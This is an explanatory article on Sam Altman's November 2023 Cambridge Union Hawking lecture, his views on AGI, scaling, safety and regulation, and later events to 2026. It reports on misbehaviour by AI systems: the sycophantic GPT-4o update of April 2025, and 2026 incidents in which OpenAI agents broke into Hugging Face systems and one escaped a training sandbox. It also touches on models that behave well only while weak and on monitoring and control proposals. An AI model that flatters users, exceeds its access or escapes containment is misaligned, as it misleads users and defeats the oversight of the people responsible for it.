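# Sam Altman's Hawking Fellowship lecture at the Cambridge Union, 1 November 2023

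## The fellowship and the evening of 1 November 2023

On the evening of Wednesday 1 November 2023, Sam Altman accepted the Professor Stephen Hawking Fellowship at the Cambridge Union on behalf of the whole OpenAI team. Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, the American AI company that makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that had introduced much of the public to AI over the previous year. He gave a lecture, which protesters disrupted, and then answered students' questions. They asked, among other things, whether the method behind ChatGPT could ever produce a machine as capable as a person, how to make such machines safe, and whether companies should let anyone download them. OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive 16 days later.

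### An award from students

The Cambridge Union is a student-run debating society, separate from the university's administration. It grew out of several college debating societies that met in the back room of a pub in 1815, according to its autumn programme, *Michaelmas Term 2023* (2023). No student debating society anywhere is older, and no other student society in Cambridge is as large, according to a profile of a recent Union president by Wolfson College, Cambridge (2023). Past guests include several American presidents and every British prime minister of the twentieth century.

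An invitation to speak at the Union is not an endorsement, since students are meant to argue with the guest. For 12 October, three weeks before Altman's lecture, the Union's programme advertised a debate, open to any student, on whether AI threatens humanity's survival. The listed speakers included Connor Leahy, head of Conjecture, a start-up working on how to make AI systems do what people intend. At 24, Leahy had reverse-engineered GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

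The Hawking Fellowship is an honour that the Cambridge Union and Stephen Hawking's family founded in 2017. According to the Union's *The Hawking Fellowship*, it goes each year to a person or group with "a significant impact on science, technology and its communication", especially if that impact affects young people. The fellow gives the Hawking lecture in the Union's chamber in the autumn term, to an audience that includes a scientific advisory panel and members of the Hawking family. The Union stresses that Cambridge students, not the university, give the award. They do so through the Union, so OpenAI's award did not come from a vote of all the university's students.

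Hawking, the Cambridge physicist, became the first fellow a few months before his death in March 2018. The next fellows were the Apple designer Jony Ive (2018), the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates (2019), the primatologist Jane Goodall (2020), the biochemist and messenger RNA researcher Katalin Karikó (2021), and the physicist and broadcaster Brian Cox (2022). The OpenAI team received the fellowship in 2023 and is still the only group to have done so. Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who discovered the first radio pulsars as a Cambridge postgraduate, followed in 2024.

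In 2025 the fellowship again went to someone from the AI industry, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI and most of its rivals use to train their models. *Jensen Huang receives the Hawking Fellowship at Cambridge* (Madhavapeddy, 2025) describes that evening from the audience and gives some idea of what these events are like. Madhavapeddy asked Huang whether Cambridge should give up exams because of AI. Huang replied that exams hide information and make students recall it, which becomes a poor test once AI makes expert information easy to get.

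### Why OpenAI, and what Hawking had said about AI

The Union explained its 2023 choice in one sentence, writing that the OpenAI team had "revolutionised the way the world sees Artificial Intelligence" by releasing ChatGPT. The release was the work of a company rather than one inventor, which fits an award to a team, with Altman delivering the lecture.

The choice of Altman is easy to defend on the basis of his impact. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, gained users faster than any previous consumer software, according to MIT's *President Sally Kornbluth and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discuss the future*. But the fellowship's terms don't require the impact to be good, and in November 2023 people disagreed sharply about whether it was.

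They also disagreed about the company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to work without needing to make a financial return. The Hermiston Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way* (2023) recounts that it adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019, which limits how much investors can earn, and that Microsoft later invested billions of dollars. The students were therefore honouring both a research team and a business with Microsoft's backing.

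Hawking himself was one of the best-known people to warn about AI. In December 2014 he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that such a machine could redesign itself at an ever faster rate, while people evolve too slowly to keep up. In October 2016, at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, he was more even-handed, saying that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity and that nobody yet knew which.

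Altman's public position was rather close to Hawking's 2016 remark, so that remark gives much less support than the 2014 one to the idea that the award betrayed its namesake. Altman had said that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" but could also bring an age of abundance, according to Telegraph.ng's report of the lecture, *ChatGPT boss says lack of AI skills risks locking older workers out*. In January 2015 Hawking signed an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI beneficial, and he had not asked anyone to stop developing it. The two men differed more in their roles than in their view of the stakes, since Altman ran a company that was building AI. We can't know what Hawking would have made of ChatGPT and the commercial race that followed it.

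### The week of the AI Safety Summit

OpenAI had released ChatGPT 11 months before Altman came to Cambridge. The company's best public model was GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the remarks that evening about what AI could and could not do refer to systems of that generation.

Governments were paying close attention to AI that week. On Monday 30 October, President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. On Wednesday and Thursday, the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Perrigo (2023) reported in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that delegates from 27 governments attended, including the United States and China. The heads of the leading AI companies also attended, as did Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had left its board.

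On the first day the governments published the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to study the risks together, but the declaration created no binding rules. On the second day the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that AI laboratories would give governments early access to their systems, though Perrigo found the announcement short on details.

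Altman gave the lecture on the Wednesday night, between two appearances at the summit. According to Telegraph.ng, he told the students that the summit had produced more agreement than he expected on the need to develop AI safely. The summit was only half over at that point, and Sunak made the announcement about early access the next day.

### What the students asked about

The main written source for what was said that evening is *Sam Altman on AGI*, a short report by the AI news site The Decoder that quotes several of Altman's answers. Students asked about open-source models (which anyone may download and run), safety, "awareness" (The Decoder's word, probably meaning consciousness), and whether bigger language models would lead to human-level AI. In one answer, Altman discussed a recent interview on regulation by Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher. He also spoke about global cooperation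 between regulators.

Telegraph.ng's unsigned report took its headline from a remark that The Decoder left out. Altman said that younger workers were starting to outperform more experienced colleagues because they were more comfortable with AI tools. He cited several chief executives of large technology companies who had noticed this. He therefore predicted that more young people would lead companies and make inventions. The student news site The Tab had reported the remark first, and several guests confirmed it.

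The claim was welcome news for a room of students, but there was little support for it. The report cited alongside it a summer 2023 survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which 58 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 said they had used ChatGPT, against 17 per cent of those aged 45 to 54 and 5 per cent of those over 55. The survey figures don't show whether using ChatGPT improved anyone's work, and many of the youngest group would not have had an office job where they could outperform an older colleague.

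### The talk and its recording

Sources give two dates for the lecture. Altman spoke on 1 November, but the Union did not put the video online until 15 November. Podm8's listing dates the podcast version 18 November. The delay seems to have been routine, since the listing gives the same date for four of the Union's recordings, including one of the singer Millie B, whom the autumn programme had scheduled for 8 October.

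Some people who saw the remarks on video thought they were new. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the idea that larger language models will lead to human-level AI, was delighted to hear Altman say that another breakthrough was needed. In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, he dated the statement "just now, November 16, 2023". The Hermiston Herald's report, published a day later, gave the correct date.

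The slip hardly matters to Marcus's argument, which contrasted Altman's tone in November 2023 with his mockery of Marcus in the spring of 2022. It matters much more to anyone piecing together the days before the board removed Altman on 17 November. Dated to the 16th, the remark looks like something he said on the eve of his dismissal, but he said it more than two weeks earlier, in the middle of a summit.

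### Four terms

Altman's answers, and the arguments over them, depend on a few words that people in the field use loosely.

A *large language model* is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Engineers first split the text into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the piece that came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct piece more probable. As the program repeats this across the training text, the model learns grammar, many facts and some ability to work through problems. To write an answer, the model predicts one piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. GPT-4 is a large language model, and ChatGPT is the product most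 people use to access OpenAI's models. OpenAI also trains its models further on human judgements of their answers, so that they respond to a question instead of just continuing it.

*Scaling* means improving such a model by using more data, more computing power and a larger network, without changing the method. Marcus, in *CONFIRMED*, defines it in much the same way, as adding data and computing power "without making fundamental architectural changes". The case for scaling rests on a regularity that OpenAI's own researchers published in 2020. So long as data and computing power do not run short, the model's prediction error L falls with its number of parameters N roughly as

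L ∝ N^(−0.076)

Doubling the size of the network therefore cuts the error by about 5 per cent, and making it ten times as large cuts it by about 16 per cent. The gains are modest, but a company can forecast them before it spends the money. The formula describes only error at predicting text. It does not show whether a low enough error would amount to general intelligence, which was the question a student asked Altman.

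*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though some definitions set a higher bar. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems must do better than people with little supervision, but only at work that someone would pay for. Telegraph.ng used a simpler definition, AI that matches human capabilities.

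*Superintelligence* is AI well beyond human ability. Nate Soares defined it more strictly in one of the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, as AI that is "smarter than the smartest humans at every mental task". Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of such systems.

Altman did not distinguish between AGI and superintelligence. The student had asked about AGI, but Altman switched to "superintelligence" partway through his answer. The Decoder quotes him as saying that a system could not be a superintelligence unless it could discover new physics. This is an odd test for either term. Human physicists already discover new physics, so a machine could pass it and still fall well short of what Soares describes. But hardly any person could pass it, so it is far too hard as a test of ordinary human-level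 ability.

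## Altman on AGI: whether language models are enough

Altman told the student that larger language models would probably not be enough for AGI, but that OpenAI should keep building them anyway. OpenAI's critics took the first point as an admission. Altman has since moved away from that view, though less than a quick comparison of his quotations suggests.

### The answer, step by step

In the passage The Decoder quotes, Altman compared OpenAI's work on improving language models to climbing a hill whose peak was "still pretty far away", and said the company could and should keep climbing. But he did not think that climbing "within reason" would produce something he saw as "critical to a general intelligence". He allowed that a model pushed "super far" might develop the missing ability. He was judging what a company could realistically build, and did not claim that scaling must fail in principle.

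Altman did not expect a language model, which learns to "clone the behavior of humans and human text", to discover new physics, so he thought "another breakthrough" was needed. He said OpenAI's next quest was to work out what it must do "in addition to a language model" to get a system that could make such discoveries. His wording suggests that a language model would still be part of that system.

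Altman is more positive about GPT-4 in a longer extract from the talk, which a reader posted under Marcus's article. He said such systems had "novel understanding", though it was "very weak", and could combine concepts in new ways. He also said that OpenAI had definitely not reached AGI and that GPT-4's flaws embarrassed the company. But he thought "the best test of all of this is just utility to people", and said that by that measure GPT-4 was already adding value to hundreds of millions of lives.

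Usefulness and discovery are very different measures. Spreadsheets are useful to hundreds of millions of people even though they understand nothing, and a new law of particle physics might be useful to almost nobody for decades. The student wanted to know whether language models lack some ability that scaling won't supply. The physics test is at least an attempt to settle that question, which usefulness can't do.

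Altman's switch from AGI to superintelligence makes it unclear what his test measures. One of Marcus's readers suggested, charitably, that Altman meant a single system that would reliably find new physics wherever there was some to find. No physicist can do that, so it would be a fair mark of superintelligence, but it would leave the question about AGI unanswered. The test makes more sense as a check on whether a system can produce knowledge that its training text does not contain. A middling physicist with one small original result would pass this check, while a perfect mimic of every textbook would fail. On this reading, it hardly matters which word Altman used.

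Even so, the argument about imitation is weaker than it sounds. The training text includes the results of experiments, and a model that predicts those results well has to capture something about the physics as well as the habits of the people who wrote them up. New results can also come from combining old ones for the first time. But physics is short of data as well as intelligence, so even a brilliant machine could fail Altman's test. Another of Marcus's readers, writing in 2026, pointed out that rival theories often fit all the existing evidence equally well, so choosing between them may take enormous instruments or a very long time.

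### A wall, diminishing returns or a distant peak

Marcus had argued against scaling in a March 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning, the method behind all the models in this dispute, uses large neural networks with many layers. He argued that the scaling laws measured how well models predicted words, which is not the same as understanding them. He added that the laws were only observations, like the decades-long trend of improvement in computer chips, and might stop holding. He cited research in which models larger than GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

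Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rule-following that ordinary software uses. His evidence included a 2021 contest at NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, so players cannot win by memorising the map. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

According to Marcus's own list, the 2022 essay also claimed that large language models would not lead to AGI and that the field needed a new paradigm. Altman mocked him for the essay that April. Nineteen months later he told a room of students much the same thing about language models, a concession on the point that mattered most to Marcus. But Marcus wanted the field to stop pushing language models further, and Altman wanted OpenAI to continue.

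Marcus's readers quickly noticed this. One wrote that "hills are not walls". Another pointed out that GPT-4 had appeared a year after the essay and was a significant advance on GPT-3. The same reader objected that Marcus now described his thesis as a suggestion that deep learning might be approaching a wall, which is hard to refute unless he says how far away the wall is. Marcus replied that Altman was "not really full Gary Marcus", but that the change was still big.

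Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, interpreted Altman's answer more narrowly, as saying that scaling "auto-regressive" language models was giving diminishing returns. Auto-regressive models, such as GPT-4, write their answers one piece at a time. LeCun still saw deep learning as the foundation, but with different architectures and training goals. His own example is JEPA, a design in which a network learns to predict an abstract summary of the missing part of its input rather than the exact words or pixels.

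Altman had not said that returns were diminishing, and in the longer extract he called the rate of improvement "so steep". But LeCun's complaint about training goals is close to Altman's worry about cloning human text, closer than anything in Marcus's case for symbols. LeCun went much further in a 2025 interview, which Roger's Note's *Yann LeCun* (2025) gives in Chinese translation. He said that scaled-up language models would be a huge memory with good retrieval and would not invent solutions to new problems. In 2026, OpenAI's models found and proved a formula in particle physics, which counts against his claim unless he would say that those models are no longer just scaled-up language models.

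### From "another breakthrough" to "we know how"

Fourteen months after the Cambridge lecture, Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He said the company had moved into the "next paradigm" of models that can do complex reasoning.

The first of these reasoning models were o1 and o3. Earlier models relied on enormous amounts of data and computing power during training. According to Fast Company Middle East, the new ones also use more computing power while they work on a user's problem. They write out a long series of intermediate steps before giving an answer.

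They learn to do this by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. Engineers take a trained language model and give it a problem x whose answer a program can check. The model writes an attempt y, including its working, and the program gives it a score R(x, y), for instance 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over many problems and attempts, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the average score:

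J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], where the model itself produces y

Ordinary language-model training adjusts θ to make a human author's next word more probable, but the formula above doesn't refer to a human author's words. If an odd line of working leads to right answers more often, training makes it more likely, even if no one has written anything like it. This is directly relevant to Altman's objection at Cambridge, because the model is no longer rewarded for copying people.

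The January 2025 claim was also more modest than it looked. TIME set it beside OpenAI's older definition of AGI, which covers only economically valuable work and so doesn't require discovering new physics. VentureBeat (2025), reporting the same essay, gave a different OpenAI definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is much harder to meet. Altman himself associated scientific discovery far beyond human capacity with superintelligence, which he called the company's next aim. At Cambridge he had not distinguished superintelligence from AGI. The statements of 2023 and 2025 therefore don't strictly contradict each other, though separating the two terms also made AGI easier to claim. Two weeks later, when rumours spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, Altman told fans to lower their expectations, according to Fortune (2025).

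Altman's forecasts later became more definite. In written testimony that the Senate Commerce Committee published in 2025, he said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. His co-founder Greg Brockman had told senators in 2016 that AGI was probably between 10 and 100 years away.

Around October 2025, an interviewer asked Altman nearly the same question he had been asked at Cambridge, about how far language models could go and what breakthroughs were still necessary. In AI + a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire* (2026), he answered that they can go far enough to build something that will "figure out the next breakthrough", which he admitted was a "very self referential answer". He also spoke of "the reasoning model breakthrough", and said he had thought OpenAI would never get another one like it. His personal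 equivalent of the Turing test was whether AI could do science, and he expected models to make important discoveries within two years. This test extends the physics test to all of science, but he no longer predicted that language models would fail it.

The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going* loosely paraphrases a later interview in which Altman called the term AGI poorly defined and said many people would say AGI had already arrived. He added that the models still could not notice a gap in their knowledge, learn overnight and come back better. Most people can do this, and it is a third measure, separate from usefulness and discovery.

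The most disputed statement came on 14 February 2026 at TreeHacks, a Stanford student event. Altman bet that there was a new architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as transformers had improved on LSTMs. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. A transformer, the design behind GPT-4, compares all the pieces of a passage with one another directly, which made it practical to train much larger models. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, called the remark a "significant retrenchment" from the claim of January 2025.

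The full interview doesn't support this. A reader who watched all of it posted a list of timestamps under Marcus's article. Altman had been asked which field of AI research was as undervalued now as OpenAI had been in 2016. He suggested new architectures as a promising area and added that models were finally smart enough to help with the search. He did not say that AGI depended on finding one. Earlier in the interview, he had told second-year students that they would "graduate to a world with AGI in it", which would be in about two years. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) independently reports that prediction. It also says Altman defended OpenAI's early bet on scaling, which he compared to "discovering a new law of physics".

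Marcus's point partly holds, since Altman would hardly bet on so large a gain if he thought the transformer was close to the best possible design. But another of Marcus's readers suggested that a better way to tell whether OpenAI had lost faith in scaling was to look at its spending. The Stanford Daily cites a Reuters report that the company expected to burn through roughly $115 billion by 2029, largely on computing, and Altman defended the spending at Stanford.

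### The physics test in 2026

The day before that talk, OpenAI announced a new result in theoretical physics. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely a collision is to have a given outcome. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes its spin relative to its direction of travel. Physicists had often presumed that if exactly one gluon is minus and the rest are plus, the amplitude is zero at "tree level", the simplest level of calculation.

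The usual argument for this relies on counting. Each of the n gluons contributes a polarisation vector, and the amplitude is zero unless every one of these vectors pairs with another or with a momentum. With a convenient choice of reference direction, no two polarisation vectors can pair with each other, so each needs a momentum. The interactions supply at most n − 2 momenta, so at least two vectors are left unpaired and the amplitude is zero.

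But the convenient choice involves dividing by a quantity that becomes zero when the gluons line up in a particular way, called "half-collinear", so the argument fails in that case. Real momenta in ordinary spacetime can't line up this way, so the physicists did the calculation in Klein space, a mathematical setting with two dimensions of time and two of space.

They worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. For four, the answer is

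A₁₂₃₄ = ½(sg₂₃ sg₄₁ + sg₁₂ sg₃₄)

where each sg is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two gluons in its label. The expression has two terms for four gluons, eight for five and 32 for six, so writing it out soon becomes hopeless. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the model GPT-5.2 Pro found much shorter forms for a special case, in which one minus gluon decays into plus gluons. It then spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, whose value is always +1, −1 or 0. An internal OpenAI model worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists checked the formula by hand, using a standard method that builds large amplitudes out of smaller ones.

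People had done a good deal of work before the model started. The Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger picked the problem because it was easy to state but remained unsolved after a lot of effort, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). The team already suspected that the amplitude was not zero, and had tried an earlier ChatGPT the previous spring, but it "just fumbled". Strominger said they might have found the trick the next day, or never. Alex Lupsasca, a co-author who works for OpenAI, called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study who was not an author, was also enthusiastic, but said this example was "especially well-suited" to AI and that he had long felt computers might be able to take over the search for simple formulas.

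Other physicists have begun to use the result. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) cites it as confirming an earlier conjecture about where these amplitudes are nonzero. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* describes how the original team extended it to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, again with help from GPT-5.2 Pro. In *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), OpenAI's rival Anthropic accepted that the result was "genuinely new" and asked how far the method would generalise.

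This result passes Altman's test if the system only has to find something in physics that its training text doesn't contain, but not if it has to find a new law of nature. The formula follows from a theory of gluons that physicists already had, and it describes a situation that no experiment has produced. Altman also spoke of a system that can "go discover new physics", which suggests one that chooses its own problems.

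The physicists could check the formula by calculation because existing theory determined the right answer, but only an experiment can test a proposed law of nature.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911, then testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Because the answer is already known, the test doesn't require new experiments or agreement on what counts as "new". The Free Press Journal described the idea in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026).

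The test would be hard to run because there is far less text from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, and a single later document in the training data could give away the answer. The system would also start with much of the groundwork done. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and argued that gravity bends light, and mathematicians had developed the geometry that general relativity would need. Passing would still mean doing something that only a handful of people could have done. Hassabis offers this as a test for AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, while Altman had used discovery to define superintelligence.

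### Reasoning training: a breakthrough or the same hill

Whether reasoning training was the breakthrough Altman asked for in 2023 depends partly on what he meant by the hill. If he meant language models that learn only to predict human text, OpenAI left the hill with o1, because it changed what it rewarded a model for instead of only adding data, computing power or parameters. Reasoning training also fits his phrase "in addition to a language model" well, since reinforcement learning starts from a trained language model and adds to it. Altman himself has called it a breakthrough, though he has an interest in saying that OpenAI found what it was looking for.

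There is a decent case for the other answer. The models still use the transformer and still start with a long stage of training on human text. OpenAI was already using human judgements to train its models before the Cambridge talk, so training with rewards was not new. Once the method worked, progress again came largely from spending more on it. Altman tends to describe all of this progress as one technology, deep learning, continuing to work.

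An experiment could help settle this. Researchers could take a language model from before its reasoning training, let it make many thousands of attempts at a hard problem, and check whether any are correct. If it regularly finds a solution this way, reasoning training mostly teaches a model to pick out solutions it could already produce through imitation, and imitation can take models further than Altman thought. If solutions appear only after reasoning training, he was right that something was missing. The problem would have to be unsolved when the model's training data ended, since otherwise the model might simply reproduce a memorized answer.

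## Altman on safety, regulation and open-source models

Altman thought OpenAI still had to search for its next breakthrough, but he expected to learn a lot about safety from products it was already selling. "Safety in theory is easy", he told the students. The hard part was making a system both safe and useful to hundreds of millions of people, which took "contact with reality". He also said that the world might one day need a global AI regulator, and that companies should not immediately make every model they train available for anyone to download. Whether these answers are right depends largely on whether people can correct a mistake after a model is released.

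### Learning from the public

In one sense, safety is easy in theory, because a chatbot that refuses every request will never help anyone build a weapon. But nobody would use it. It is harder to build a chatbot that helps a nurse with drug doses and refuses a poisoner who asks nearly the same question.

The remark is much less convincing about superintelligence. In July 2023, four months before the lecture, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligent systems and admitted that it had no solution. Altman now describes the problem differently. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, call alignment (getting an AI to do what people intend) "itself a hard research problem".

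OpenAI calls learning from reality "iterative deployment". The company trains a model, tests it, releases it while it is still imperfect, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. The policy goes back to 2019, when OpenAI feared misuse of GPT-2 and released progressively larger versions over about nine months. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls that fear "misplaced" but credits it with leading OpenAI to the policy. He also supports the policy because society needs time to get used to each new level of ability.

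At Cambridge, Altman also listed checks that go with this policy, which The Decoder reported as testing, external experts, monitoring systems and best practices. Outside experts try to provoke behaviour that the staff did not think to test for, and monitoring can catch what everyone missed. Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022, was unimpressed at the time. He later said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, that OpenAI had given the testers little guidance and that simple tricks still got around the version with safety training. He thought better of the company after seeing the finished product.

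The main objection is that iterative deployment depends on people noticing mistakes in time and being able to undo them. Soares and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI able to overpower humanity would differ from every weaker system that engineers could safely practise on, so they could not recover if their methods failed the first real test. A model might also behave well only while it was too weak to do otherwise, in which case years of smooth releases would be poor evidence of safety.

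OpenAI's answer, published earlier in 2023, was that building in secret for years would be worse, because a company that did so would eventually make a much bigger leap with much less experience. This is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't show that small steps remain safe as systems become more capable. Altman now concedes part of the objection. In *Our principles*, he writes that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy and that he expects periods when the company must solve serious alignment problems before going further.

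### The flattering update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which around 500 million people were using each week. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them absurdly. It praised terrible business ideas and, in one widely shared exchange, a user's decision to stop taking medication. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

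OpenAI explained the cause on 2 May. When it trains a chatbot by reinforcement learning, the score for an answer y to a request x combines several signals:

R(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + …

Each R measures a quality such as correctness or helpfulness, and each w sets how much that quality counts. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often like answers that agree with them, so the new signal rewarded agreement. OpenAI believed the new signal had also weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

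OpenAI had run the kinds of checks Altman described at Cambridge. The new model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear), and it released the model. OpenAI later said the release was the wrong decision.

Altman can fairly claim that the public found in a weekend a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. A company that relied on theory might never have learned how much one extra signal could matter. OpenAI reversed the update within days, promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and said it would treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch.

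His critics can reply that OpenAI did not need half a billion people to discover sycophancy, since researchers at Anthropic had published a detailed study of it in October 2023, shortly before the Cambridge lecture. More awkwardly for Altman, contact with reality helped cause the failure, because both the thumbs ratings and the trial measured what users liked. He had told the students that the best test was "just utility to people", and by the measures OpenAI was using, people found the flattering model useful. The public noticed the problem because the flattery was crude enough to laugh at, and a subtler version could have pleased everyone for months.

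### Failures before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that this happened during an internal test. In September, another agent escaped a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models.

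Neither failure depended on a public release, so careful releases could not have prevented either one. OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company monitors everything its Astra model does, including its written reasoning, and requires alignment tests before its own staff can use the model widely.

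Altman went further at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, saying companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. In 2023 he had called the theoretical work easy and stressed how much a company can learn only after building something. The two positions are compatible if the new rule covers only the most dangerous systems, but someone has to do the theoretical work of identifying those systems in advance.

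### A regulator like the nuclear agency

The nuclear body Altman took as his model for a global regulator was probably the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though reports of the lecture don't make this clear. The Decoder calls it the "Nuclear Regulatory Authority", but no international organisation has that name, and Telegraph.ng mentions only a global regulatory body. Fortune China (2023) reports that Altman co-wrote a blog post in May 2023 calling for an organisation similar to the IAEA to police advanced AI, and in HKS Student Policy Review's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* he suggests "an IAEA for advanced AI systems".

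The name matters because the IAEA does a different job from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can order one to shut down. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. If they find a violation, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot force a government to do anything.

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new American agency should license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. A week later, he said that the world should treat the largest systems at least "as seriously as we treat nuclear material", according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching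 him the importance* (2023).

Fortune (2023) reported that fifteen days after the Cambridge lecture, Altman said current AI did not need heavy regulation. He said global supervision might make sense later, once a model could match the output of a whole company, then a country, then the world.

This plan's weakness is that institutions are slow. The IAEA opened in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima, and several more countries have built nuclear weapons since. An AI regulator that starts only when a model can do the work of a country may arrive after the important decisions have been made. The agreement Altman was pleased to see at the AI Safety Summit was also fragile. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration.

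Inspection would be harder too. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that inspectors can examine an enrichment plant, while companies train models inside data centres that outsiders can hardly see into. Inspectors could still find the enormous buildings needed to train the largest models and count the specialised chips inside. But a finished model is a file, and anyone who steals a copy can hide it far more easily than uranium.

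### From licences to "disastrous" and back

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe and make companies get government approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He still thought some rules were useful, but he had become more afraid that they would go too far.

Altman could say that in 2023 he had wanted licences only for the most powerful models, while Cruz was asking about a heavy system of advance approval for AI in general. But a licence is a form of advance approval, and he did not repeat his 2023 proposal at the hearing. The politics had also changed, as President Trump had scrapped Biden's executive order and the hearing was about beating China. OpenAI's lobbying had changed earlier. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed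 safety duties on developers of the largest models.

In 2026 OpenAI began to support binding rules again. Lehane asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and endorses four California bills, admitting that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them. He says the company changed its mind because of the recent jump in what models can do. About a year after Altman's answer to Cruz, OpenAI also agreed to give its GPT-5.6 models first to partners approved by the American government, according to SiliconANGLE.

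Altman also made more international proposals. In June, he and Pachocki wanted an organisation that could help the world slow down work on the most advanced models. In July, he suggested a US-led forum that would set standards and share the technology with countries and companies that followed them. On 30 November, he and Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that the case for building AI is the same as the case for limiting it, since both are meant to keep people in control.

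The November proposal would measure progress by *perplexity*, a score of how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of T pieces, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. Lower is better.

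Perplexity is attractive because laboratories can calculate it easily and use the scaling law to forecast it before training. But it is an odd way to compare a model with people, since Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were already worse at predicting text than quite small language models. Reasoning training can also make a model far better at mathematics or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss the abilities that worry people most. OpenAI seems aware of part of this problem, since it says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

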